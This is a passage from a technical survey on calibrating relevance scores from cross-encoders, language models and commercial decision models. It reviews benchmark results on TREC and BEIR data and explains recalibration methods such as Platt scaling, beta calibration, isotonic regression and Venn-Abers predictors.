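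For relevance, the levels can be the grades that human assessors use. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, gave Jev the four grades of the TREC Deep Learning track, a yearly search evaluation. A grade 0 passage has nothing to do with the query, a grade 1 passage seems related but does not answer it, a grade 2 passage contains some answer, and a grade 3 passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. If the relevance event is "grade 2 or higher", its probability is p₂ + p₃. The expected grade, p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃, can order passages differently from this probability.

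| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | P(grade ≥ 2) | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Passage B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

In this invented example, passage B is more likely to be relevant, but passage A has the higher expected grade. Dividing the expected grades by 3 gives 0.67 for A and 0.53 for B, which are not the probabilities that the passages are relevant.

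Ordinary language models can also supply such distributions. Zhuang and colleagues computed how likely FLAN-UL2 was to produce each of the four grade labels, then scaled these likelihoods to add up to 1. An earlier study, *Beyond Yes and No*, had used this method for ranking but did not establish whether the probabilities were calibrated.

### Seven scorers against human grades

Zhuang and colleagues tested FLAN-UL2, three decision models and three cross-encoders on the TREC Deep Learning data from 2019 to 2021. The decision models were Jev, Cloudflare's Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Perplexity's pplx-decider (27 billion). The cross-encoders were MiniLM-L6, bge-reranker-v2-m3 and monoT5-3B. Every model scored the top 100 passages from BM25. The evaluation used only the query-passage pairs that an assessor had graded, which left 2,257 pairs for 2019, 2,859 for 2020 and 2,786 for 2021.

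The native score was the sigmoid of the logit for the cross-encoders and p₂ + p₃ for FLAN-UL2 and the decision models. The researchers fitted Platt scaling, which has a slope and an intercept, to each model's scores on the 2019 pairs and applied it unchanged to the later years. The 2021 data were the stricter test because they came from a new collection of passages.

| Model, 2021 data | Brier, native | Log loss, native | ECE, native | Brier, corrected | Log loss, corrected | ECE, corrected | AUC |
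|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.476 | 2.373 | 0.503 | 0.188 | 0.554 | 0.108 | 0.766 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.280 | 0.984 | 0.291 | 0.177 | 0.523 | 0.121 | 0.811 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.327 | 1.160 | 0.359 | 0.193 | 0.557 | 0.177 | 0.823 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.237 | 0.783 | 0.248 | 0.171 | 0.514 | 0.124 | 0.831 |
| Clef-flash | 0.202 | 0.596 | 0.212 | 0.172 | 0.519 | 0.115 | 0.836 |
| Jev | 0.213 | 1.315 | 0.211 | 0.147 | 0.478 | 0.100 | 0.861 |
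| pplx-decider | 0.192 | 0.611 | 0.212 | 0.144 | 0.447 | 0.094 | 0.878 |

No model's native scores were calibrated. Of the 2021 pairs that Jev scored above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. The shares for FLAN-UL2 and MiniLM were 64% and 42%. The native scores of all three cross-encoders had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that a scorer would get by always returning 0.5. MiniLM's scores were about 50 percentage points too high on average.

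Jev's native log loss was much worse than its Brier score suggests. It returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 pairs, and 158 of these scores did not match the assessor's judgment. Zhuang and colleagues replaced 0 and 1 with values one millionth away to avoid infinite losses, so each of these mistakes has a log loss of 13.8. Together, the 158 mistakes account for 0.78 of Jev's log loss of 1.315. Limiting Jev's scores to between 0.01 and 0.99 would have reduced its log loss to about 0.80, close to FLAN-UL2's.

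The correction improved every model on all three measures of probability quality, on both the 2020 and 2021 data. On the 2021 data, Jev's Brier score fell from 0.213 to 0.147, and MiniLM's fell from 0.476 to 0.188. The gap between them shrank from 0.263 to 0.041, so about 84% of the original gap came from the scale of the scores. High scores remained somewhat too high after the correction.

### What is left after the correction

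Most of the remaining differences come from discrimination. The correction cannot change the AUC, which ranges from 0.766 for MiniLM to 0.878 for pplx-decider. After correction, every model except monoT5 has an ECE between 0.094 and 0.124, so these models are about equally well calibrated.

Splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty shows roughly how much of the difference between models comes from calibration. Uncertainty is identical for all models because they scored the same pairs. If the calibration gaps are similar across bins, reliability is close to the square of the ECE, which is 0.010 for Jev, 0.012 for MiniLM and 0.031 for monoT5. The 0.002 difference between Jev and MiniLM explains little of the 0.041 gap between their Brier scores, so resolution is the main cause. Calibration may explain almost half of the 0.046 gap between monoT5 and Jev. monoT5 also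 has a higher AUC than bge-reranker-v2-m3 but a worse corrected Brier score, which suggests that its 2019 correction fitted the 2021 data poorly.

These results favour some decision models, but not all of them. Jev had a significantly lower corrected Brier score than FLAN-UL2 and all three cross-encoders in 2021, but in 2020 its score did not differ significantly from that of bge-reranker-v2-m3 (0.123 against 0.128). Clef-flash performed about as well as Jev in 2020, but only about as well as FLAN-UL2 on the new passages. The difference between Jev and pplx-decider in 2021 was not significant, nor was Jev's advantage over FLAN-UL2 in AUC.

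### Transfer to other collections

Zhuang and colleagues also applied the 2019 correction to four collections from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many kinds of search. The collections were TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research), DBPedia-Entity (encyclopedia entries), TREC-NEWS and Robust04 (both news). The table shows averages across them. The test did not include Clef-flash or pplx-decider.

| Model, BEIR collections | Brier, native | Log loss, native | ECE, native | Brier, corrected | Log loss, corrected | ECE, corrected |
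|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.241 | 1.251 | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.685 | 0.181 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.215 | 0.938 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.703 | 0.191 |
| monoT5-3B | 0.204 | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.552 | 0.095 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.177 | 0.578 | 0.124 | 0.199 | 0.611 | 0.179 |
| Jev | 0.197 | 1.044 | 0.175 | 0.214 | 0.654 | 0.206 |

The correction lowered the log loss of Jev and the cross-encoders on all four collections, but only monoT5's Brier score improved on every one. Jev's Brier score improved on the two news collections and worsened on the other two, and FLAN-UL2's worsened on all four.

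A correction that pulls scores away from 0 and 1 reduces the penalty for confident mistakes, which improves log loss most. It can still leave the average score too high or too low for a new collection, which worsens the Brier score and ECE. The definition of relevance was also looser on BEIR, where grade 1 was enough, than in the data behind the correction, which required grade 2. Because the subject changed too, the results do not show how much each change contributed.

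### The calibration promise and its tests

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Almeida (2026) announced Jev and promised that all its answers come with calibrated probabilities. Almeida credits a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. TypeSafe has not published the training data or the reward, so outsiders cannot check what the method calibrates the model to. Almeida also explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than calibration. A scorer that is right 66% of the time when it gives 0.9 and 40% of the time when it gives 0.7 would satisfy it.

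In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that Jev's probabilities cannot be calibrated for every user. Jev gives two companies the same probability for the same text and question, even if spam is common at one and rare at the other. This objection matters most for borderline texts. If the odds of spam at one company are a fifth of those at the other, a text with a correct probability of 0.5 at the second company should get 0.17 at the first, but a text with 0.999 should still get 0.995. The same probabilities can therefore be nearly right for both companies if the model separates the classes almost perfectly, but not if it is often unsure.

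In text classification, Jev's calibration depends on the task and the form of the question. Meng (2026) reached this conclusion in the audit *How Far Can a Commercial Decision Model's Probabilities Be Trusted?*, according to Zhuang and colleagues. Other tests support it:

- *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that probabilities for choice questions were well calibrated and those for single yes-or-no questions slightly underconfident. When Jev answered a separate yes-or-no question about each of 28 emotions, it predicted "yes" too often, because it could not take into account that usually only one or two apply.
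- *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) used questions with known true probabilities and found the opposite order, with choice questions calibrated worse than yes-or-no and score questions.
- Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev choose among 77 customer intents. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

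The wording of the question also affects calibration in relevance scoring. Dinzinger and colleagues tested Jev with two questions about each passage in the TREC Deep Learning data from 2019 to 2023. Jev's ECE was 0.075 for whether the passage answers the query, and 0.224 for a looser question that also accepted information directly addressing the query. The first question matches the assessors' definition of grade 2 more closely. Ranking quality hardly differed between the two questions.

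Zhuang and colleagues found that recalibration removes most of the effect of the question's wording. On the 2021 data, Jev's native Brier score was 0.322 with a question that offered only two levels of relevance and 0.213 with the assessors' question. Recalibrating each question separately lowered these scores to 0.156 and 0.147. Six further wordings had native Brier scores between 0.196 and 0.308, but after recalibration all were within 0.006 of the assessors' question. The wording thus mainly changes the scale of Jev's scores, which labelled data can correct, and has little effect on their order.

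Jev's ECE on relevance varies with the test setup, so neither 0.075 nor the 0.211 from Zhuang and colleagues is a general figure. The 0.075 is an average over five years of data, for a yes-or-no question with all 100 passages in the input. When Dinzinger and colleagues gave Jev one passage at a time, the ECE for the same question rose to 0.125.

### Three kinds of training on one base model

Comparisons between Jev and older rerankers cannot separate the effect of decision training from that of a stronger language model. Dinzinger and colleagues therefore compared models built on the same Qwen base model: the untuned chat model, versions that others had fine-tuned as decision models, and versions fine-tuned as rerankers. The table shows ECE for the base models with at least 4 billion parameters. For each, it lists the decision model and the reranker with the lowest ECE on the stricter question.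 Rerankers have a fixed prompt, so the change of question doesn't apply to them.

| Base model | Untuned | Decision model | Reranker | Untuned, looser question | Decision model, looser question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.218 | 0.296 | 0.216 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.231 | 0.113 | 0.257 | 0.383 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.165 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.283 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.117 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

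With the stricter question, decision training improved calibration on all four base models. But the untuned models gained about as much from the stricter question as the decision models did, and with the looser question the decision models lost most of their advantage over rerankers. The last two rows show the two rerankers that Dinzinger and colleagues trained with the additional log loss. The 9B version was as well calibrated as the best decision model of its size, while Prism-9B, a published reranker on the same base, had an ECE of 0.242. An ordinary yes-or-no loss can therefore provide much of the calibration expected from decision training.

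The decision model Kev-4B was better calibrated than the reranker Prism-4B but weaker at discrimination. When Dinzinger and colleagues kept every passage with a score of at least 0.5, Kev-4B reached an F1 of 42.6 and Prism-4B 51.0. Calibration helped more when they added up the scores of each query's judged passages to estimate how many were relevant. On the 8B base, the decision model's estimate was off by 7.6 passages on average and the reranker's by 12.9, compared with 8.6 for always guessing the median. The untuned 27B model had the smallest error, 5.8.

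Recalibration can also make calibration worse when the data used to fit it are labelled differently from the test data. In the same study, Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the rerankers on 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, which marks about one passage per query as relevant. On the TREC data, where many more passages count as relevant, the correction raised the ECE of their 9B reranker from 0.111 to 0.231. A scorer that returned 0 for every pair would have an ECE equal to the prevalence, about 0.25, so the corrected scores must have been close to 0 nearly everywhere. Zhuang and colleagues used the same type of correction successfully because their 2019 labels came from the same kind of assessment as their test labels.

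### Saturated and tied scores

Some decision models return the same score for thousands of pairs. Tatar and Şener measured how often this happened when Jev and OpenAI's Decisions interface scored documents for scientific claims from the SciFact collection. In pools of mostly random documents, the OpenAI model gave 97.5% of the pairs a score of exactly 0. Among the 50 documents that a dual encoder retrieved for each claim, it gave 78.4% of the pairs a score of 0 and 2.1% a score of 1. Jev never returned 0 or 1, but it also produced many ties because it used only 96 different values in the mostly random pools and 99 in the retrieved lists.

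Most ties did little harm to the rankings because they involved only documents without a relevance label. In 289 of the 300 random pools, documents on both sides of the top-ten cutoff had the same OpenAI score, but only 17 pools had a tie within the top ten between labelled and unlabelled documents. When Tatar and Şener broke the ties in the retrieved lists at random 100 times, the average nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top, stayed between 0.748 and 0.758.

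Ties can still change the result of a close comparison. Zhuang and colleagues found that giving Jev three relevance levels instead of two lowered its nDCG@10 by 0.008 when tied passages kept their BM25 order but raised it by 0.011 when they were ordered randomly. Ties matter more for systems that keep only the generated label. FLAN-UL2 generated the lowest label for 4,793 of 5,000 passages in TREC-COVID, so the tie-breaking rule determined most of the order.

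Recalibration cannot recover the information lost when scores saturate. About 11,750 of the 15,000 retrieved pairs had an OpenAI score of 0, and recalibration based only on the score must give them all the same probability. Platt scaling also needs the score's logit, which is undefined at 0 and 1, so someone must first choose substitute values for those scores.

Whether Jev returns exact zeros seems to depend on how people use it. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an early review of the evidence, reports that Jev's probabilities have two decimal places and that no zeros appeared in a test with 2.4 million answers. Zhuang and colleagues did get zeros when they sent score questions through a different service. Anyone who plans to recalibrate Jev therefore needs to check whether their own setup returns zeros.

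Tatar and Şener did not test calibration, and most of their pairs have no human judgment. Their averages can still be used to compare the sum of the scores with the number of documents known to be relevant. In the random pools, the OpenAI scores add up to 341 and the Jev scores to 867, against 339 known relevant documents. In the retrieved lists, the sums are 1,137 and 1,681, against 298. The OpenAI sum thus matches the known total almost exactly in the random pools, where the negatives are easy, but is nearly four times the known total in the retrieved lists, where the documents resemble the claim. The retrieved lists probably contain relevant documents that nobody has labelled, which may explain some of the excess.

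## Correcting the scores so that they read as probabilities

Recalibration uses labelled data to estimate how often pairs with a given score are relevant, then replaces the score with that estimate. It adjusts the model's scores without changing the model, so the same methods work for a support vector machine, a cross-encoder and a commercial decision model.

### The procedure

The evaluator draws queries like those the system will serve, collects candidates with the system's retriever, and has assessors label them under the chosen relevance event. The scorer must not have trained on these queries, because its scores on training pairs are usually too extreme. A random sample of candidates may contain very few relevant ones, so assessors can label a larger share of the high-scoring pairs if the fit corrects for the uneven sampling. If they label every pair scored above 0.5 but only one in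 20 of the rest, each labeled pair from the rest gets a weight of 20 in the fit.

The evaluator then chooses a type of map, a function from native scores to probabilities, and fits it on some of the queries, usually by minimising log loss. The evaluator uses a second set of queries to choose between competing maps and a third set, used only once, to measure the error to report. A second correction applied after the map needs its own data too. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* therefore splits its validation data into three parts, one to fit the calibrator, one to fit the second correction and one to choose among variants of that correction.

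A calibration map has to be refitted when the retriever, the wording of the question or the type of document changes. Maps fitted on one TREC year improved the scores for a later year, but a map fitted on the sparse labels of MS MARCO made scores worse. A simple test is to label a new random sample and compare the number of relevant pairs with the sum of the corrected scores. If the two differ only because the proportion of relevant pairs has changed, refitting the intercept is enough.

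### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration

Write p for the native score and x = ln[p/(1 − p)] for its logit. Three common maps are

temperature scaling: p′ = σ(x/T)

Platt scaling: p′ = σ(ax + b)

beta calibration: p′ = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with an intercept of 0, and Platt scaling is beta calibration with a = b. The table applies one example of each method to five scores.

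| Native score | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 0.5, b = −1 | Beta, a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In the Platt column, a score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.60. Multiplying that by the slope of 0.5 and adding the intercept of −1 gives 1.30, and σ(1.30) = 0.79. In terms of odds, the slope takes the square root and the intercept multiplies the result by e⁻¹ = 0.37, so odds of 99 become 9.9 and then 3.7. The correction lowers scores above 0.12 and raises scores below it.

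Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged, so it cannot correct a scorer whose probabilities are all too high. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling on boosted trees for six tabular datasets, including hospital and credit records. The average log loss was 0.376 for the native scores, 0.346 after temperature scaling and 0.300 after Platt scaling. The calibration error, measured as a root mean squared gap, fell from 0.130 to 0.122 with temperature scaling and to 0.026 with Platt scaling, so most of it was error that temperature scaling cannot correct.

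Platt scaling fails when the true curve is not a sigmoid in the logit, for example when a reranker is overconfident only in its highest scores. The beta map in the table corrects this case by lowering 0.99 to 0.91 and leaving 0.01 unchanged. The values substituted for scores of exactly 0 or 1 also matter, because confident mistakes at these extremes can strongly affect the fitted slope. Zhuang and colleagues required the slope to be positive. Without this constraint, a small, noisy sample could produce a negative slope and reverse the ranking.

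The number of relevant pairs limits these fits more than the total number of labels does. With ten relevant pairs, the intercept would have a standard error of at least 0.32 even if the slope were known, which leaves the odds uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. With 100 relevant pairs, that factor can fall to about 1.2. Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels, and beta calibration needs the most because it fits three parameters.

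### Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers predictors

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of relevance never decreases as the score rises. It sorts the labelled pairs from lowest to highest score and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it pools the two and replaces both with their average. It repeats this until no estimate is higher than the one after it.

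| | Lowest score | | | | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling the 1 and the 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The only decrease in these five labels is between the second and third pairs. Pooling their labels gives 0.5 for both, and the sequence no longer decreases, so the fit is finished.

The estimate of 1 at the top rests on two pairs, and the estimate of 0 at the bottom rests on one. If 70% of all pairs with such high scores were relevant, two random pairs would both be relevant 49% of the time, yet the map assigns a probability of 1 to every new pair in this range. A single non-relevant pair there makes the log loss infinite. In Lavi and colleagues' experiments, isotonic regression had nearly the same Brier score as Platt scaling (0.091 against 0.090) but a much worse log loss (0.342 against 0.300), as one would expect if a few estimates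 of 0 or 1 were wrong.

Isotonic regression needs more labels than maps with a few parameters because it estimates the probability for each step separately. An estimate from 25 pairs has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. According to the scikit-learn guide, isotonic regression is at least as good as a sigmoid only above roughly 1,000 examples.

Venn-Abers predictors show how far each estimate depends on a single label. For a new pair, they fit isotonic regression twice, once with the new pair labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1, and read off its estimate each time. The two results, p₀ and p₁, combine into one probability:

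p′ = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

Suppose the new pair scores above all five in the example. If it is labelled 1, it extends the top step and p₁ is 1. If it is labelled 0, it must be pooled with the two relevant pairs below it, so p₀ is 2/3. The combined probability is 1/(1 − 2/3 + 1) = 0.75. Above a top step of k relevant pairs, the formula gives (k + 1)/(k + 2), so the probability approaches 1 only as k grows.

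Whichever of p₀ and p₁ corresponds to the true label is guaranteed to be calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) overstates this guarantee by saying that the interval from p₀ to p₁ must contain the true probability if the data are independent and come from one distribution. A true probability of 0.6 at the top of the scale could easily produce the five labels above, yet it lies outside the interval from 0.67 to 1. The guarantee no longer holds when new pairs come from a different pool. With few labels, the interval is wide and the combined probability stays far from 0 and 1 even for pairs that the scorer ranks well.

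### What recalibration does to the ranking

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration with positive slopes are strictly increasing, so they preserve the ranking and the AUC. Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers predictors never reverse the order of two pairs but can tie them. In the five-label example, a relevant pair outscores a non-relevant one in 5 of 6 comparisons. After pooling, the one wrong comparison becomes a tie, which counts half, and the AUC rises from 0.83 to 0.92. That gain is measured on the same labels that determined the pooling. On new pairs, a tie is as likely to replace a correct order as a wrong one, or more likely if the scorer ranks better than chance.

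A correction that uses only the score cannot make a weak scorer better at separating relevant from irrelevant texts. A system that needs both a ranking and probabilities can rank by the original score and apply thresholds to the corrected score.

### Twenty-one classifiers and five recalibration methods

The largest recent comparison is a benchmark by Manokhin and Grønhaug. They trained 21 classifiers on 30 two-class datasets with five-fold cross-validation. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression and naive Bayes to boosted trees and pretrained neural networks for tabular data. They applied five methods to each classifier: Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn-Abers predictors and Pearsonify, a recent method that builds intervals around the probabilities.

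Venn-Abers predictors lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression raised log loss slightly, and Pearsonify raised it a lot. The averages overstate the typical gain because a few very large gains dominate them. Beta calibration improved log loss in 67% of cases, Venn-Abers predictors in 63% and Platt scaling in only 50%. Beta calibration improved the Brier score in 58% of cases and Venn-Abers predictors in 54%, and the average improvement was about 4%.

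Recalibration often harmed classifiers that were already good. CatBoost (boosted trees), TabICL (a pretrained network) and the explainable boosting machine had better average log loss ranks without it. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear model, generally improved with recalibration.

Some of the harm may come from how Platt scaling was set up. Manokhin and Grønhaug define recalibration as a map from probabilities to probabilities, and their formula puts the score s directly into a sigmoid, σ(−As − B). If s is a probability and not a logit, no choice of A and B leaves every score unchanged. For a perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best such sigmoid turns 0.99 into 0.93 and 0.01 into 0.07. Platt scaling on logits avoids this, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every score unchanged.

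The calibrator's data was also taken from the training set, so each recalibrated model had learned from fewer examples. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of recalibration from that of the smaller training set. The smaller training set did have some effect, because beta calibration changed the AUC by 0.06% on average, and a strictly increasing map cannot change the AUC on its own.

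Holding out labelled queries to fit the calibration map leaves fewer for training the model. This matters for a logistic regression with few labels, but not for a pretrained reranker, which nobody retrains. Cross-fitting reduces the problem. The developer trains the model on four fifths of the queries, scores the remaining fifth, repeats this for each fifth and fits the map on all these scores.

The benchmark supports starting with beta calibration and Venn-Abers predictors and comparing them with uncorrected scores. It contains no text, so its percentages are weak evidence about encoders. On film reviews, Lavi and colleagues found that Platt scaling and beta calibration each cut the log loss of a fine-tuned DistilBERT from 0.503 to 0.328. On tweets labelled with six emotions, where the classifier was better calibrated to begin with, the best simple corrections cut log loss only from 0.167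 to 0.158.

### When errors differ by query

As with cosines, a single map applies the same correction to every query. Lavi and colleagues give an example in which all pairs score 0.5, but 70% are relevant in one half of the data and 30% in the other.

They use this example to argue against ECE. A correction that recognises the groups but moves the scores only halfway, to 0.6 and 0.4, lowers log loss from 0.693 to 0.632 but raises ECE from 0 to 0.1. They conclude that ECE ranks the two versions wrongly. But ECE measures calibration correctly here. The new scores discriminate better but are worse calibrated, since pairs scored 0.6 are relevant 70% of the time. Platt scaling with a slope of 2.1 would then remove the calibration error and lower log loss to 0.611.

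Fitting a separate map for each query would solve the problem, but it requires labels for that query, which reviewers in a legal case have and a search engine facing a new query does not. A common substitute is to normalise the scores within each query, for example by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose one query's four candidates have logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and another's have −2, −6, −6 and −6. After normalisation, both sets become 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. This removes noise if the difference of 6 was an arbitrary offset left by a ranking loss, but if the second query's logits were lower because it has no relevant candidate, it removes the evidence of that. The method assumes that every candidate list has a similar mix of relevant and non-relevant passages.

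A more careful approach keeps the level as a separate input. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), a paper on questions with compound answer options, fits a logistic regression to each score's standardised value, its rank and the highest score for the same question. The highest score can show that none of the options is any good. For search, a developer could similarly add the query's highest logit to Platt scaling:

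p′ = σ(ax + b + c · x_max)

All passages of a query share x_max, so the correction preserves their order. It can reorder passages from different queries and so change the AUC over the whole pool, unlike a correction that uses only the score.

*MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same principle for online shops. A small neural network takes the ranker's score and features of the query, the user and the device, but not of the item, and outputs the probability of a click. Training penalizes the network wherever its output falls as the score rises, which discourages such reversals but doesn't rule them out.

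They tested the method on 200 million result lists from the Polish marketplace Allegro and about 5 million from AliExpress. Their main measure is ECE computed separately for each device or country and then averaged, and they report an improvement of more than 10% over other methods. The probabilities describe clicks, which depend on more than relevance. For AliExpress, they kept only lists with at least one click, so that model's scores are too high for ordinary lists, many of which get no clicks.

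LinkedIn uses a related correction in its live search, according to *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026). A layer modelled on isotonic regression takes the raw score and its context and returns a general probability, plus a separate one for each of the top 25 positions. Taking position into account raised the AUC for clicks in job search from 0.670 to 0.710. Clicks are more common near the top of the page whatever is shown there, so this gain doesn't mean that the system recognises relevant jobs better.

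### Separate maps for clusters

Lavi and colleagues find groups automatically by sorting the classifier's internal vectors for the examples into clusters (four by default), then fit a calibration map for each cluster. To keep the maps for small clusters close to the global map, they add a penalty of λ times the squared distance between each cluster map's parameters and the global map's. A new example gets a weighted average of all the maps, with most weight on those of the nearest clusters.

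On the tabular data, the best clustered version had a lower log loss than the best global map in all 36 comparisons, but by only 0.5% on average. The global maps had already reduced log loss by about 20%. On two datasets, removing the penalty raised log loss by 1.3%, more than clustering had lowered it.

The results for text are mixed:

| DistilBERT on film reviews | Log loss | Calibration error |
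|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.503 | 0.141 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.363 | 0.087 |
| Temperature scaling by cluster | 0.327 | 0.072 |
| Platt scaling | 0.328 | 0.072 |
| Platt scaling by cluster | 0.327 | 0.073 |
| Platt scaling by score range | 0.300 | 0.013 |

Using clusters improved temperature scaling considerably, but only enough to match ordinary Platt scaling. The largest further gain came from fitting a separate Platt map for each range of scores, which uses no information about the text, so the main remaining error was in the shape of the global curve. On the emotion data, using clusters made two of the three maps slightly worse.

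None of these experiments tested the scoring of passages against queries. Clustering query vectors would help a search engine only if queries on similar topics have similar calibration errors. An evaluator can check this by drawing a reliability diagram for each cluster before fitting any correction.

### Separate maps for predicted labels

The gap between confidence and accuracy can also differ between "relevant" and "not relevant" decisions. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* measured this on six relevance datasets. On the US shopping dataset, decisions with equal confidence after recalibration differed in accuracy by 27 percentage points between the two predicted labels, but by at most about 4 points when the labels were shuffled. On three other datasets, with two, four and five labels, the difference was between 57 and 61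 points.

The paper's method fits one non-decreasing curve per predicted label, from confidence to the probability that the decision is correct. It leaves the class probabilities and decisions unchanged and uses the new probability only to choose which decisions to trust. If a system keeps the half of its decisions that look most reliable, the curves raise the accuracy of that half from 72.8% to 78.0% on average. A single curve for all labels leaves it at 72.8%, because it cannot change how the decisions are ranked. Adding one constant per predicted label to the logit of the confidence gives 77.7%, so the exact shape of the curves matters little.

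For two labels, a missing intercept could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a model's odds of relevance are always twice what they should be. At a confidence of 0.7, its "relevant" decisions are then right 54% of the time and its "not relevant" decisions 82%, a gap of 28 points. Platt scaling on the probability of relevance would remove the gap with an intercept of −ln 2. The paper compared five recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, but not Platt scaling, so its results do not show how much a label-wise curve would improve on Platt scaling. Its main scorers were also simple linear models with accuracies between 39% and 78%. The method still improved error detection on one dataset with a stronger boosted-tree model.

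### Training classifiers on softer targets

Some methods modify training to produce better probabilities. One of these, label smoothing, helps only where a classifier would otherwise be overconfident, as Desai and Durrett's results for RoBERTa showed.

Mixup trains on blends of two examples. With a random weight λ between 0 and 1, it combines their vectors and their labels in the same proportion:

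x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

In mixup training, a blend of 70% of a relevant example and 30% of a non-relevant one has a target of 0.7, so the classifier has to give intermediate scores. Words cannot be averaged, so Zhang and Vaidya (2021), in *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, blended BERT's vectors for individual tokens, at a randomly chosen layer, or at the final [CLS] position. The table shows confidence-ECE in percent.

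| Task | Ordinary training | Mixup at [CLS] | Mixup at a random layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 25,000 texts | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Film reviews, 32 texts | 29.0 | 21.0 | 3.4 |
| Does one text imply another? | 27.6 | 20.8 | not tested |
| Does a passage answer a question with yes or no? | 24.8 | 21.8 | not tested |

Blending at a random layer worked best for film reviews, where individual words carry much of the sentiment. Zhang and Vaidya expected it to disrupt syntax, and it slightly reduced quality when they tried it on judging grammar. They therefore used only the [CLS] version for the two tasks with pairs of texts. Those tasks are the closest to relevance scoring, and an error above 20% remained in both. Mixup leaves less error to correct in these tasks, but recalibration is still needed.

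### Ranking losses that fix the level of the scores

The calibrated softmax loss of Yan and colleagues (2022) addresses a problem specific to rankers, the arbitrary offset for each query. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) explains that it does this with virtual candidates. In a simple version, every query gets one extra candidate with a fixed score of 0 and a fixed label y₀:

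L = −Σᵢ yᵢ ln[ e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)) ] − y₀ ln[ 1 / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)) ]

Here sᵢ and yᵢ are the score and the grade of passage i. The loss is lowest when each candidate's softmax share equals its share of the total expected grade, where the total includes y₀. Dividing a passage's share by the virtual candidate's share gives e^(sᵢ) = E[yᵢ]/y₀. With y₀ = 1, passages with expected grades of 2.4 and 0.6 should score 0.88 and −0.51. An ordinary softmax would fix only the difference between the two scores, 1.39.

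*Explain then Rank* tested this loss on text. Its own method has a language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, explain how a passage relates to the query. A BERT ranker then scores the passage from the explanation alone. In one version, the language model judges relevance and gives reasons, and the system samples several answers and keeps each sentence that adds something new. In the other, the model writes arguments for and against relevance. Disagreement between the samples or the arguments should indicate a middling grade.

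The table shows results on 67 TREC test queries. Scores and errors are on the assessors' scale from 0 to 3, and nDCG measures ranking quality.

| Ranker | nDCG | ECE | Class-balanced ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT reranker, native scores | 0.799 | 0.320 | 1.205 |
| The same, Platt scaling adapted to grades | 0.799 | 0.125 | 1.141 |
| The same, fine-tuned with calibrated softmax | 0.776 | 0.221 | 1.093 |
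| Explanations with a verdict | 0.815 | 0.067 | 0.996 |
| Explanations for and against | 0.822 | 0.428 | 0.862 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 25% matches the fall in class-balanced ECE from 1.141 with Platt scaling to 0.862 with explanations for and against. Class-balanced ECE averages the error within each true grade, and a calibrated scorer does not generally minimise it. Explanations for and against have a worse ordinary ECE than the native scores. The results for explanations with a verdict are more convincing, because their ECE is roughly half that of Platt scaling and they also improve the ranking. Both versions also had a lower ECE than Platt scaling on a Japanese-organised web search collection, though it had only 16 test queries.

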